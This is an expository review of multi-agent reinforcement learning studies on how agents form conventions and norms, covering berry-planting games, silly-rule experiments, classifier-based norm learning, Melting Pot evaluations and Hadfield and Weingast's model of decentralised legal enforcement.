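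Larger rewards may also affect how the agents learn. The training method includes a small bonus for keeping behaviour varied, and this bonus has less influence when berries are worth more. The smaller group might therefore have started planting consistently before the majority did. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of the incentive.

Köster and colleagues expected that a group would also benefit if some members preferred its colour more strongly than others, because the keenest might start planting first and draw in the rest. They tested this with three groups of eight. In two groups, every agent got 3 points for its favourite berry. In the third, agents got between 2 and 5 points, with the same average of 3. Over six runs, the uniform groups generally spread their colour more successfully.

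The paper concludes that a group has to act uniformly to reach critical mass. The way the rewards were varied may also have contributed to the result. If the rewards were whole numbers, any member that got 5 points had to be balanced by two that got 2, so more members were below the average than above it. The members with weak preferences would also be the first to give up on their colour. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that a few members with strong preferences could help a group whose other members had preferences at least as strong as their rivals'.

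### A brighter colour

The agents also responded to a colour's brightness, which did not affect their rewards. Köster and colleagues gave four equal groups a field in which one colour was brighter than the rest. Its red, green and blue pixel values added up to 450, compared with 200 for each of the others. The brighter colour became dominant, and when the researchers brightened a different colour, that one became dominant instead.

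They compare the effect to Schelling's focal points, options that people choose because they stand out, but the mechanism is different. Schelling's students picked Grand Central Station because they expected others to think of it. The berry agents' networks add up pixel values, so bright plants produce a stronger signal and have more influence on what the agents learn. All 24 networks have the same architecture and therefore the same bias, which is enough to break the tie between equal groups.

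So the agents had no rule, but they shared something that favoured one colour. Köster and colleagues used colours with the same total brightness in most of the other experiments, so brightness can't explain why red spread in the long run.

### Zaps, walls and indifferent agents

Researchers disagree about whether the power to punish helps groups act together. In this game it hindered coordination. When Köster and colleagues disabled the zapping beam, the field ended up closer to a single colour, with lower average entropy than in the default game.

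Disabling the beam had the opposite effect in the 2017 apple game, probably because removing pickers with the beam protected the supply of apples. Berries, by contrast, ripen according to the mix of colours, regardless of how many the agents have eaten, so removing an agent does not protect the supply and takes away a possible planter for 200 steps.

Nothing in the rewards encouraged agents to zap others for planting the wrong colour, so the zaps in this experiment weren't necessarily punishments. The result suggests that agents disrupt a convention when they zap for their own advantage, but it doesn't show what consistent punishment would do. Vinitsky and colleagues later gave agents a motive to punish in line with their group, and one colour took over more often.

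In another variation, walls divided the map into four quadrants connected at the centre. The agents zapped one another more, presumably because they had less room to escape and had to compete for nearby berries. Köster and colleagues also tested agents that earned the same from every colour and so had no conflict of interest. These agents lowered the entropy of the field and earned more.

The averages in these comparisons cover several runs per condition, so they are more reliable than the single trajectories. But Köster and colleagues say only that there were "multiple" runs, which makes it hard to judge how large the effect of disabling zaps is.

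### A test of quick switching

The last experiment tested whether agents could change their convention from one episode to the next. Köster and colleagues trained 12 networks, instead of 24 with permanent places in the game. Five preferred red, three blue, two green and two yellow. For each episode, the researchers filled the 24 places by drawing at random from the 12 networks, and the same network could appear several times.

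The balance of tastes therefore changed from episode to episode. The agents learned a convention over many episodes and kept to it whatever the draw, although they could have reached a more uniform field by noticing which group was largest each time and settling on its colour. The authors treat quick adjustment as a common sign of model-based behaviour, so the agents' failure to adjust fits their description of the agents as creatures of habit.

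It was a rather weak test, because the agents had little to gain from learning to adapt. On average 10 of the 24 players preferred red, and another group outnumbered them in fewer than one episode in five, so always working towards red was a good policy in most episodes. To adapt, agents would also have had to judge early in the episode how many players preferred each colour, using only the planting they could see in a small window around them.

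Model-free training may still allow fast adaptation, despite this result. Köster and colleagues cite earlier work on meta-learning, in which ordinary reinforcement learning produces a network that can use its memory to adjust its behaviour within an episode. The berry agents have this kind of memory, so their failure to adapt quickly may be due more to this game and the length of training than to habit learning in general.

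### Later studies

As of December 2026, no one appears to have directly replicated the 2020 experiments. Later researchers have used the smaller three-colour game or built different games.

*Altared Environments* reports the closest thing to a contrary result. With free zapping and no rule, eight agents that preferred red and eight that preferred green failed to settle on either colour. This agrees with the 2020 result for four equal groups, but it does not support the idea that such groups will eventually converge. Vinitsky and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the 2020 study, cite that study as evidence that agents which share no information usually fail to coordinate on a good outcome unless the environment is unusually favourable. Their reading is more cautious than that of the 2020 study itself, which emphasises how conventions emerge.

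The later failures are consistent with the earlier successes because the game had changed. With linear ripening, short-sighted agents have little reason to plant, even if they all like the same colour.

La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, used a version with two groups to study how to reduce differences in reward between slower and faster agents. Their experiments don't test whether a convention forms.

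A different game provides better evidence that learning agents can settle on an arbitrary common choice. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026), agents sometimes formed a band that travelled in one direction. In those runs, on average 96% of the cooperators and 86% of the defectors favoured the band's direction, even when they saw the same thing on both sides. The researchers then replayed simplified versions of the learned behaviour from 50 such runs. The band still travelled in 49 of them when they kept the preference for a direction, and in none when they removed it. The 2020 study has no comparable test of which learned habits keep a colour dominant. The agents in the travelling band had no conflicting tastes to overcome, so their task was easier in that respect.

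*Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026) covers populations of different sizes, whereas Köster and colleagues always used 24 agents. Agents could tend a crop by watering it and removing a competing plant, or they could live off a wild plant. They took up farming only in small populations and only when the wild plant grew slowly enough. In larger populations, more agents ate the crop without tending it, and cultivation died out.

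## 2020 to 2022: rules hidden in the rewards for punishing

In the 2020 planting experiments, zapping hindered agreement on a colour, probably because agents had no more reason to zap one that planted the wrong colour than any other. A hidden rule gives them that reason by building a classification of behaviour into the rewards for punishing. Agents gain reward for zapping an agent that has broken the rule and lose reward for zapping any other, but they aren't told what the rule is.

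The method comes from a different berry game, which Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022) to study how a group learns to avoid a poisonous berry, and whether a second, pointless taboo could help. Four of the six researchers also worked on the 2020 planting study. They released a first version of the poison experiments in January 2020, nine months before the planting study.

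### A berry that poisons slowly

Eight agents, drawn at random from a population of 12, play for 1,000 steps. Berries come in 24 colours and are so plentiful that the agents don't compete for them. Each berry is worth 4 points, but the pink ones are poisonous. From 100 steps after an agent eats a pink berry, each berry it collects is worth only 1 point, and no agent can see who is poisoned.

By the time the poison acts, the agent has eaten many other berries, so it is hard to tell which one did the damage. The training method probably makes this harder. The networks learn from 100-step stretches of play, which are too short to include both a pink berry and its effect, so an agent can connect the two only through its memory and its own estimate of future reward. The researchers compare the poison to maize, which harms people's health in the long run unless they first soak it in an alkaline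 solution. Many cultures soak it without knowing why this helps.

A rule can replace the slow penalty with a faster one. If pink berries are taboo, the game changes an agent's colour as soon as it eats one. Only the other agents can see this mark. An earlier draft, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), explains that the mark is hidden from the offender because an agent that saw its own mark would know at once which berry had caused it.

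Any agent can fire a punishing beam. The agent that fires loses 20 points, and the agent it hits loses 35. If the target is marked, the punisher also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears. An agent that fires without checking for a mark loses points unless at least 57% of its targets are marked (20 ÷ 35). The gain of 15 equals the reward from nearly four berries for a healthy agent and 15 berries for a poisoned one, so poisoned agents have more reason to chase offenders.

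An agent that eats a taboo berry gains 4 points now but may lose 35 soon after if it is punished. It scores better on average by leaving the berry alone once the chance of punishment is above about 11%, even without counting the poison. The group as a whole loses 20 points every time someone punishes a marked agent.

The researchers compare the berry game to medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker could declare an act unlawful, but ordinary citizens enforced the law. Citizens had to shun outlaws and could take their property. In the game, the program determines which acts are unlawful, and the agents enforce the rules.

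### The argument for silly rules

The idea of adding a pointless taboo comes from an argument about human societies. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) distinguish important rules, such as speed limits, from "silly" ones, such as dress codes. Other people benefit directly when someone follows an important rule but not when someone follows a silly one, although they may care deeply about the silly rule.

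Their example is arrow-making among the Awá people of Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, yet in one season they carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips and used only nine of them. They use only dark feathers and smoke them, though the smoking seems to serve no practical purpose. The others mock the one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers.

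Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that such rules help people find out whether their group still enforces its rules. In their model, members meet in pairs, one as the potential victim of a violation and the other as a bystander. An outsider breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses. Members can leave for a payoff of zero, so if they have no other losses, staying is worthwhile only if more than half the group are punishers. They don't know the share of punishers and must estimate it from the members they meet. Silly rules add meetings in which they can learn about others without risking a loss.

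Punishers provide the extra information by signaling what they are, which slightly reduces their payoff at every meeting. In simulated groups of 100, members always began by expecting 60% of the group to be punishers. When this was correct and they were as confident of it as if they had already observed 50 members, silly rules only made groups more likely to shrink or collapse.

The result changed when members were as unsure about the share of punishers as if they had observed only two others. Meeting a single non-punisher would then cut their estimate from 60% to 40%, low enough to make leaving look sensible. When the signalling cost was low and 90% of meetings concerned silly rules, about three quarters of groups survived for 250 time units, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. If the true share of punishers was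 only 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. The researchers count this as an advantage, because people were losing points by staying.

The poisonous-berry experiment tests the broad claim that a silly rule can benefit a group, but not this explanation for it. Members of the 2018 groups know all the rules, and each is permanently a punisher or a non-punisher, whereas the berry agents have to learn both what their group punishes and how to punish. The experiment also uses "important" in a different sense. The rule against pink berries wouldn't count as important under the 2018 definition, because the poison harms only the agent that eats it.

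### When each rule pays off

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three conditions, training each population for a billion steps.

| Condition | Berries that mark the eater | Populations | Time spent poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | None | 5 | Does not fall |
| Important rule | The poisonous one | 15 | Falls |
| Silly rule | The poisonous one and one harmless one | 15 | Falls faster and further |

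Agents in groups without a rule never learned to avoid the poison. Firing at one another always lost them points, and they were the quickest to stop, which should have put them ahead at the start. But after the initial learning, both kinds of group with a rule earned more, even after subtracting the points lost to punishments.

Adding the silly rule raised rewards further in the middle of training. The researchers divided training into ten periods and compared the groups' total rewards in each. Groups with the silly rule earned significantly more than those with only the important rule in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, roughly 300 million to 600 million steps (t = 3.94, 3.26 and 2.43; p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022). The difference in the sixth period is not significant after correcting for the ten comparisons, so the evidence for a lead is strong only up to about 500 million steps. The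 paper reports no significant advantage in the other periods.

One would expect a temporary lead if the second taboo mainly speeds up learning. At first it causes more violations and more punishments that reduce income. Late in training, groups with one taboo have had time to catch up, and agents have little left to learn from the extra rule. A group that cared only about its eventual income would have little reason to adopt the second taboo.

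### Learning to punish before learning to obey

The agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked agents. Then they hit marked agents more and more often. Later they ate fewer taboo berries, which left fewer offenders to punish, so the number of punishments fell too.

According to the researchers, a silly rule helps because skill at punishing carries over from one taboo to another, while learning to obey one taboo doesn't teach an agent to obey the other. The mark looks the same whichever taboo an agent has broken, so chasing and hitting an agent that ate the harmless berry is good practice for chasing and hitting one that ate the poisonous berry. An agent that has learned to avoid one colour still has to learn about the other. With two taboo colours, the agents break more rules early on and so get more practice at punishing. They then punish agents that eat pink berries sooner and more reliably,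 which makes it easier to learn that pink berries are bad. Later in training, groups with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than groups with one.

Differences between populations partly support this account. Among the 15 populations with only the important rule, those that punished most in the first 200 million steps spent the least time poisoned in the next 200 million (r = −0.79). Among the populations with the silly rule, the correlation was weaker and could easily be due to chance (r = −0.39, p = 0.15). The researchers point out that these populations all punished a lot early and spent little time poisoned later, which leaves less variation to correlate.

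They also tested agents individually, putting copies of the networks from 20 points in training into a room containing only one berry or one marked agent. They timed how long each copy took to eat the berry or zap the agent, up to 30 steps. The agents did not learn during these tests. Those trained with the silly rule were more likely to avoid the poisonous berry and punish the marked agent, so the difference came from what they had learned, not just from whom they met.

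The comparison between conditions is good evidence that the second taboo caused the improvement, because the researchers chose which populations got it. The evidence that it worked by giving agents practice at punishing is weaker, because a second taboo also gives agents more experience of being punished, which might make them warier. Marking some agents at random could help separate the two explanations, because it would provide practice at punishing without giving anyone another berry to avoid.

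### What the designers supply

The researchers decided which berries were taboo and gave agents what they call a "hefty" reward for punishing offenders. The experiment therefore can't explain where rules come from or why anyone would enforce them. It also doesn't penalise agents that fail to punish, although the researchers expect that others would learn to punish these agents if the game marked them too. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) studies the complementary problem of how agents work out what the rules are, but leaves open why they should obey them. Vinitsky and colleagues had meanwhile let agents learn from one another what to punish.

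The task is also much easier than establishing a monoculture. An agent that avoids pink berries is better off whatever the others do, and it gives up very little because there are so many other berries. Agents don't need partners to avoid a berry, so there is no start-up problem, and there is no shared stock for free riders to exploit. The agents converge on not eating one or two colours out of 24 and can differ in everything else. Each population has only 12 members, and the researchers say they still need to test whether larger populations behave the same way.

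### Silly rules for language models

In 2026, researchers began using silly rules to test language models, because a model can't have learned an invented rule from its training text. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a newcomer into simulated places such as a café and gives it 200 steps to work out a hidden rule. Any agent that breaks the rule gets a red cross for one step, which everyone can see, including the offender. The newcomer must then complete errands in new situations without breaking the rule.

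The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, managed this in 55.3% of episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when told the rule, so its main difficulty was discovering the rule rather than following it. The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and almost nothing from watching others comply. The poisonous-berry agents also had to be punished themselves to learn which berries to avoid, since they couldn't ask or reason about the rule.

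In *Reading the Room* by Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), a newcomer joins a group of models that discuss exam questions but won't share their reasoning unless the newcomer follows an invented convention, such as writing "brimble" for "because". When the group also had harmless habits that nobody enforced, newcomers copied these along with the real rule, even when copying them carried a penalty. When Li and colleagues gave the other agents an irrelevant habit, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook it for the rule, but they tested this only with eight rules that it had already mastered. The newcomer in their set-up also has more evidence, because it can see other agents being punished. In the discussion groups, only the newcomer is refused, because every established member follows the convention.

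### From avoiding a berry to planting one

The hidden-rule method needs only a visible sign of what an agent has done, a way to punish the agent, and rewards for punishing that depend on the sign. The planting game of Köster, McKee and colleagues already had the first two in its coloured avatars and zapping beam. A designer can add a rule favouring red by rewarding zaps at avatars of any other colour and penalising zaps at red ones, as *Altared Environments* did in 2024.

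The three-colour game differs from the poison game in two ways. In the poison game, the mark means "punishable" whatever the rule is, so punishers never need to know which berries are taboo. In the three-colour game, a green avatar shows only what its agent planted, and the others must learn from their rewards that green is punishable. The rule also requires agents to plant, whereas they can comply with a taboo by doing nothing. An agent that only eats will eventually turn neutral and become a target, so one rule can discourage both planting rival colours and free-riding.

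The planting rule is now important in the 2018 sense, because much of the benefit of obeying it goes to other agents. It also has a silly part, which is the choice of red. The group has a reason to plant a single colour, but green would serve it equally well because equal numbers of agents prefer each colour.

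## 2021 to 2023: agents learn what their group punishes

In the hidden-rule experiments, designers decided which behaviour agents should punish. In 2021, Vinitsky and colleagues left that decision to the agents. In their Classifier Norm Model, each agent gets a small reward for punishing whatever the rest of its group punishes, so the group's own early behaviour can determine the rule.

### A shared record of zaps

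An agent needs to know what its group punishes before it can punish the same things. Vinitsky and colleagues give all agents a common record. Whenever an agent has another in range and its own beam is ready, the record gains an entry. The entry counts as disapproval if the agent fires on its next step, and as approval otherwise. It also includes the image the agent saw just before choosing.

One image is enough because an avatar's colour shows what the agent last planted or, if it is grey, that the agent has probably been eating. The researchers compare this to seeing chocolate on a child's face and inferring that the child ate a cookie. They also imagine a use in traffic, where cars would upload a recording whenever one driver honks at another. Many earlier methods for getting agents to cooperate require them to see one another's rewards, which competing companies might refuse to share.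 Data about honking is less sensitive, although in the berry game each agent still learns from what all the others see.

Each agent trains its own classifier on the record. This is a neural network, separate from the one that chooses actions, that takes an image c and returns Ψ(c), an estimate between 0 and 1 of how likely the group is to disapprove. For M entries the loss is

L = −(1/M) Σ [z ln Ψ(c) + (1 − z) ln(1 − Ψ(c))],

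where z is 1 if the agent zapped and 0 if it didn't. Training adjusts the classifier to make L smaller. If a zap follows an image that the classifier rated 0.9, the entry adds only 0.11 to the sum, but if the rating was 0.1 it adds 2.30.

According to the appendix, zaps are rare, so each training batch contains 32 zaps and 1,024 missed chances to zap, and the loss is averaged over each set separately to give them equal weight. As a result, the classifier rates a scene above 0.5 when it leads to a zap more often than average, even if zaps are still rare in that scene.

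Suppose half the possible targets are grey and half are red, and agents zap 12% of the grey ones and 8% of the red ones. With equal weighting, a well-trained classifier rates grey targets at about 0.55 and red ones at 0.44, so grey counts as disapproved and red as approved. With the plain formula, it would rate them at 0.12 and 0.08, and both would count as approved.

### A reason to punish like the others

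The classifier affects behaviour through an internal reward, which Vinitsky and colleagues add to the points from berries:

- Ω = +α if the agent zaps and Ψ ≥ 0.5
- Ω = −β if the agent zaps and Ψ < 0.5
- Ω = 0 if the agent doesn't zap.

In the berry game α is 0.2 and β is 0.4, so a zap that agrees with the classifier earns a tenth of the reward for a favourite berry, and one that disagrees loses twice as much. An agent that zaps indiscriminately gains internal reward only if more than two thirds of its targets are disapproved. The action network also receives the classifier's output as an input, so it only has to learn how to respond.

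Nothing in Ω rewards an agent for obeying. The pressure to obey comes from the zaps, which may give a short-sighted agent a reason to plant when the berries alone don't. The extra harvest from planting comes too late to matter much to such an agent, but a single planting action changes its avatar's colour at once. If half the field has the leading colour, the agent can eat two berries on average after planting before it turns grey.

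Because an avatar's colour is only a sign of work, agents can pursue the right colour for its own sake. Vinitsky and colleagues found that agents recoloured berries rapidly just to avoid looking like free riders, until the researchers made avatars less likely to turn grey in a uniform field.

If punishment eliminates a behaviour, the record no longer contains examples of it, and the classifier may forget what it had learned about them, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To prevent this, Vinitsky and colleagues freeze the classifier partway through training. The freeze comes after 50 million steps according to their main text, but their appendix gives 100 million for the berry game and 50 million for the pollution game described below. The agents keep learning how to act, so their actual zapping can still drift away from the frozen classifier's predictions.

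### Results in the planting game

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the planting game with 20 seeds and compared the new agents with ordinary actor-critic agents. The classifiers soon predicted zaps well, and their accuracy stayed fairly high after the freeze, which suggests that what the groups punished did not change much.

With the Classifier Norm Model, the mean monoculture fraction in the second half of episodes rose above 50%, higher than the baseline curve. The agents also earned more, even after subtracting what zaps cost their targets. (This total leaves out the internal reward.)

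A mean of just over 50% is still far from a monoculture, because with three colours, m = 0.5 is only a quarter of the way from an even mix to a uniform field. The runs behind the mean also varied widely, with some seeds close to a single colour and others near the middle. Vinitsky and colleagues plot the individual seeds but report no significance test. They also tried three sizes of internal reward before choosing one, but didn't tune the baseline's settings for this comparison.

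On the colour simplex, groups with the classifier moved further from the centre and closer to the corners than groups without it, in both the first 200 million steps and the next 250 million. Seeds that reached a corner mostly stayed there. Late in training, one seed fell back into full free-riding and a few others shifted slightly.

The total number of zaps did not visibly change, so the groups didn't earn more by fighting less. Agents' choice of targets changed instead. Vinitsky and colleagues compared how likely agents were to be hit while wearing each colour. With the classifier, there was a larger penalty for being grey or wearing the second most common colour instead of the dominant one. This gave grey agents a stronger reason to start planting and planters a stronger reason to stay with the dominant colour.

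### How a chance pattern becomes a rule

At the start of training, agents have no reason to zap one colour more than another, but by chance they may hit grey avatars slightly more often than red ones. Because of the equal weighting in its training, the classifier gives the two colours opposite labels even though the difference is small. Agents then gain by zapping grey avatars and lose by zapping red ones, which widens the difference, and the new entries in the record make the classifier more confident. Red planters also get zapped less, so more agents plant red.

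Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. It addresses both of the game's problems. If the group punishes grey avatars, free-riding becomes less rewarding, and if it also punishes green and blue ones, planters have a reason to choose red even while red is rare.

The initial pattern may not be entirely random. The researchers suggest that early zaps could come from a simple selfish habit, such as hitting an agent that competes for a visible berry. An agent that stays near ripe berries has often just eaten one, so it is likely to be grey. Zaps meant to clear away competitors could therefore fall mostly on free riders by accident, and the classifier would record this as the group's disapproval of grey. The experiments don't test for this.

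The classifier learns only from what agents have zapped, not from what they like to eat, so a rule can take hold whether or not it is a good one. If the agents happen to plant blue early on and punish free riders, blue planters become the approved group and the field turns blue. This happened in several runs, although blue is no agent's favourite.

If the agents share the harvest equally, an all-blue field is worth two thirds as much to the group as an all-red or all-green one, but more than twice as much as the even mix. It also gives everyone the same income. A blue convention is therefore much better than none, but it's hard to leave for a better one. An agent that plants red in a blue field risks being zapped long before there is enough red to benefit anyone. Vinitsky and colleagues did see a little drift in the mostly blue fields, perhaps because no agent prefers blue.

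Freezing the classifier probably makes early accidents last longer. After the freeze, the agents can still change what they plant and whom they zap, but the internal reward keeps favouring the old rule.

Vinitsky and colleagues attribute the wide variation between runs to this arbitrariness. But for every seed they also randomly drew a learning rate and a bonus for varied behaviour, each from a tenfold range. Some groups may therefore have failed to agree because they learned too slowly or explored too much, rather than because their early zaps favoured no particular target.

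### The pollution game and what the agents need

The second test is a cleaning game. Agents eat apples, worth 1 point each, which grow only if somebody cleans up one of two kinds of pollution. Apples grow faster the more unequal the two amounts of pollution are, and none grow if agents clean both kinds equally. The agents therefore have to agree on which kind to clean, just as they have to agree on a berry colour in the first test. Each agent would also rather eat while others clean. Avatars take the colour of the pollution they last removed and turn grey after eating 21 apples without cleaning.

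(The growth formula in the appendix must contain a misprint. As it stands, it gives practically the same growth rate for every mix of pollution, which would leave nothing to agree on.)

Over 10 seeds, groups with the Classifier Norm Model settled on one kind of pollution and earned considerably more than the baseline groups. Unlike in the berry game, they also zapped more in total, which is further evidence that the gain does not come from zapping less overall.

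The pollution game has fewer agents and runs faster, so Vinitsky and colleagues used it to test which parts of the design matter. They ran ten seeds for each change.

| Change to the agents | Effect on the group's income |
|---|---|
| The classifier never freezes | A large early rise, then a rapid decline |
| Each agent learns only from zaps it observes itself | Better than the baseline, but worse than with the shared record |
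| α and β are both 0.9, instead of 1 and 2 | Slightly lower, but still better than the baseline |

The freeze makes the most difference. Vinitsky and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline without it and can't say which is right. The classifier may forget how to identify free riders once they become rare, and free-riding then returns. Or agents may keep zapping some cooperators through random exploration, and the classifier may learn from this that cooperators should be punished.

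The equal weighting gives some support to the second explanation. Because the classifier compares each scene with the average, it tends to classify some scenes as disapproved even when everyone in the group cooperates. If all the avatars have the approved colour, some will still be standing where zaps are slightly more common, and the classifier will rate those scenes above 0.5. An unfrozen classifier would then keep classifying new things as offences. A run with a fixed threshold for disapproval could test this, but the paper doesn't include one.

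Agents can still learn something useful from private records, without a common database. Each agent sees only nearby zaps, so it has fewer examples to learn from and its estimate of the rule is noisier.

The last change is harder to interpret because it makes the penalty equal to the reward but also cuts the penalty from 2 points to 0.9, which is less than an apple is worth. An agent can then profit by zapping an approved neighbour to get its apple. Either the equal values or the lower penalty could explain the small loss of income. Vinitsky and colleagues made none of these changes in the berry game, where the internal rewards are much smaller relative to the food.

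### Why zaps helped here and hindered in 2020

In the 2020 planting game, Köster and colleagues found that agents came closer to a single colour when they couldn't zap. This is probably because what agents punish matters more than how much they punish. Zaps in the 2020 game removed agents that could have planted and taught them little about what to plant. The 2021 agents zapped about as often as their baseline, but aimed more of their zaps at grey avatars and those of a rival colour.

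The two results don't fully settle the matter, because the games differ in size, ripening and what a zap does. Vinitsky and colleagues also didn't run their game without the beam. They showed that coordinated zapping works better than uncoordinated zapping, but a group without beams might also have done better than the baseline, and possibly as well as the group with classifiers. Testing this would require running all three conditions in the same game.

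Designers no longer choose the rule, which emerges in training, but they still supply the incentive to conform, the coloured avatars and the shared convention that a zap means disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that the classifier can learn only rules about what is visible in a single image. They also accept that some games might lead such agents to harmful or deeply unfair rules, but they count this as an advantage for simulating human societies, since real norms can be harmful too.

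### The planting game as a standard test

A group that has settled on a colour has learned to live with its own members, but it may not cope with unfamiliar agents. The Melting Pot suite was built to measure whether it can. The first release, in 2021, had about 85 tests. Agapiou and colleagues describe the second, which had more than 250 tests in over 50 games.

Researchers may train their agents in a game by any method and for any length of time. The suite then tests the agents alongside computer players they did not encounter in training, and scores the agents on their average reward. The agents' networks are fixed during the test, so they have to adapt using only what they observe in the episode. In some tests, the agents under study are the majority and must maintain their own habits when unfamiliar players join. In others, they join an established group and have to work out its convention.

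*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* gives scores for the 2021 version of the berry game, in which all the agents under test prefer red. A3C is the kind of actor-critic method that most berry experiments use, and OPRE and V-MPO are other learning algorithms. The "specialist" trained directly on the test, which the other agents could not do.

| Situation | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Specialist | Random actions |
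|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the group they trained in | 63.8 | 61.4 | 33.1 | – | −17.8 |
| Joined by one stranger that plants green | 42.6 | 36.4 | 60.7 | 66.8 | −18.9 |
| Four visitors among twelve green planters | 137.5 | 140.3 | 125.5 | 161.2 | −1.5 |
| Sixteen copies of one agent | 51.1 | 43.2 | 32.9 | – | −18.1 |

By the yield calculation, each of these agents would score about 34 points from an equal share of a field that nobody replants, and 151 from an equal share of one that was red from the start. The V-MPO agents scored 33.1 in their own group, as would be expected if they hardly planted at all.

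This may explain their odd result with the lone green planter. According to the designers, the residents should zap this stranger before it replants too much. The stranger did hurt the A3C and OPRE agents, but the V-MPO agents' income nearly doubled when it arrived, presumably because the group finally had an agent that planted. A rule to punish anyone who plants green protects a red convention. The V-MPO agents had no convention, so the rule would have harmed them.

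The visitors' scores among twelve green planters are the highest in the table, although the visitors prefer red. The designers intended this test to measure whether visitors give up their own colour and adopt the local one. But an equal share of a field that was green from the first step would bring a visitor only about 76 points, so visitors who scored 137 must have eaten much more than their share while their hosts did the planting. A high score shows that an agent can do well under another group's convention, but it may do so by free riding.

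Agents trained on their group's average reward, instead of their own, did far worse as visitors, scoring between 14 and 39 points. Yet one such group had the best score of all, 92.4, when playing among its own members. The agents did worse as visitors possibly because they had learned to work for a red field and kept trying to build one where they had no chance of succeeding. The paper suggests more general causes, such as the difficulty of tracing a shared reward to any one agent's actions.

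The second release gave half the players a preference for green. After a change in its reward scaling, the actor-critic method now had the best average score across the whole suite, but Agapiou and colleagues still saw room for improvement in the vast majority of tests.

### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition that used four of the suite's games, including Allelopathic Harvest. More than 600 people took part. In the practice tests for Allelopathic Harvest, the entrants' agents visited a group of green planters, visited a group of red planters, and hosted strangers that planted one colour or the other. The final ranking used 51 unseen tests across the four games, with 80 episodes of each.

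Eight of the 23 teams in the final scored higher overall than the best earlier method. The winning team used no learning and instead wrote separate instructions for each game. In the berry game, its agents went to the nearest ripe berry, turned other berries red when there was nothing to eat, and zapped any green player that came within range.

Other leading teams also chose red in advance. One wrote rules that made its agents plant red even when they preferred green. Another gave its agents extra reward for planting red and for zapping anyone who planted a different colour, much as in the hidden-rule experiments. Once every agent planted red, there was nobody left to zap and the agents forgot how to do it, a familiar problem that the team solved by adding players that acted at random. A third team rewarded planting red and got its best results without any reward for zapping. It had wanted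 to reward whichever colour was currently dominant, but ran out of time to build this.

Choosing red in advance removes the start-up problem within a team because its agents already agree, but it doesn't help them recognise that they have joined a group with a different convention. If four visitors keep planting red among twelve green planters, everyone is worse off, including the visitors. The visitor tests were meant to expose this mistake.

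The results fit this. Trivedi and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the separate abilities of eight entries from their scores, and all eight had low estimates on the berry game. The entry with the highest estimate on this game came from a team that did poorly overall. Each team had only 51 results, so small differences between teams mean little, but chance can't easily explain why all eight estimates were low.

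High-scoring entries also tended to leave the strangers around them with little, especially when the entries followed fixed instructions. In another game, two agents from the same team recognised each other, removed the only stranger nearby and then divided its territory. The contest ranked teams only on what their own agents earned. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that it should have used several measures of the whole group's welfare and ranked the teams game by game. Under the ranking it used, a team could win without being good at the berry game, and could do well by treating everyone outside the team as an obstacle.

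## 2024: a hidden rule compared with a rule on display

Some of the contest teams built a preference for red into their agents, where outsiders couldn't look it up. Human groups usually make their rules easier to find, so a newcomer can ask an elder, read a notice or consult a court. In 2024, *Altared Environments* tested whether learning agents also do better when the rule is on display. Agents earned a reward for punishing anyone who didn't plant red. Some groups could learn this rule only from their rewards, while others could also see the approved colour on an altar.

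The experiment builds on a theory of law that one of the researchers, the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, had developed with the political scientist Barry Weingast.

### Punishment without police

In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) ask how a group without police can enforce rules when punishment is up to ordinary members. Their model has one seller and two buyers, who pay in advance. The seller can save money by delivering something worse than it promised. The only penalty is that buyers may stop buying from it for a period.

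Suppose each buyer pays 10, a proper delivery costs the seller 6, and the seller values next period's profit at 0.9 of this period's. Cheating one buyer saves 6. If only the victim stays away, the seller loses a profit of 4 next period, worth 3.6 now, so cheating pays. If both buyers stay away, the loss is 7.2 and cheating doesn't pay. In general, it takes both buyers to deter the seller when

δP ÷ (1 + δ) < c < 2δP ÷ (1 + 2δ),

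where P is the price, c the cost of a proper delivery and δ the discount factor.

The buyers therefore have to punish the same acts, but each has its own idea of what counts as a bad delivery and doesn't know the other's. They need a classification institution, which is a shared source of verdicts on which actions may be punished. Examples include village elders, a merchants' guild and the English common law.

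Hadfield and Weingast argue that a buyer would give up a purchase over a wrong done to somebody else because boycotting is a signal. A buyer that keeps buying shows that it no longer supports the common standard. The other buyer then stops boycotting too, and the seller can cheat them both.

Suppose the good is worth 15 to a buyer and the seller would otherwise cheat in one delivery out of five. An unprotected buyer earns 2 per period on average, and a fully protected one earns 5. A buyer who joins a boycott loses 2 once and gains 3 in every later period. If the institution's verdicts match the buyer's own only half the time, the later gain falls to 1.5 per period, and if they match rarely enough, the buyer won't join.

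Hadfield and Weingast derive several features of the rule of law from this need for volunteers. The verdicts have to cover both buyers' interests, leave little doubt about what is punishable and stay much the same over time. Buyers with unusual needs must be able to get a hearing. Hadfield and Weingast don't assume that anyone values fairness. If the boycott can work without a third buyer, the rules can ignore that buyer's interests. Their example is two members of an elite and a peasant.

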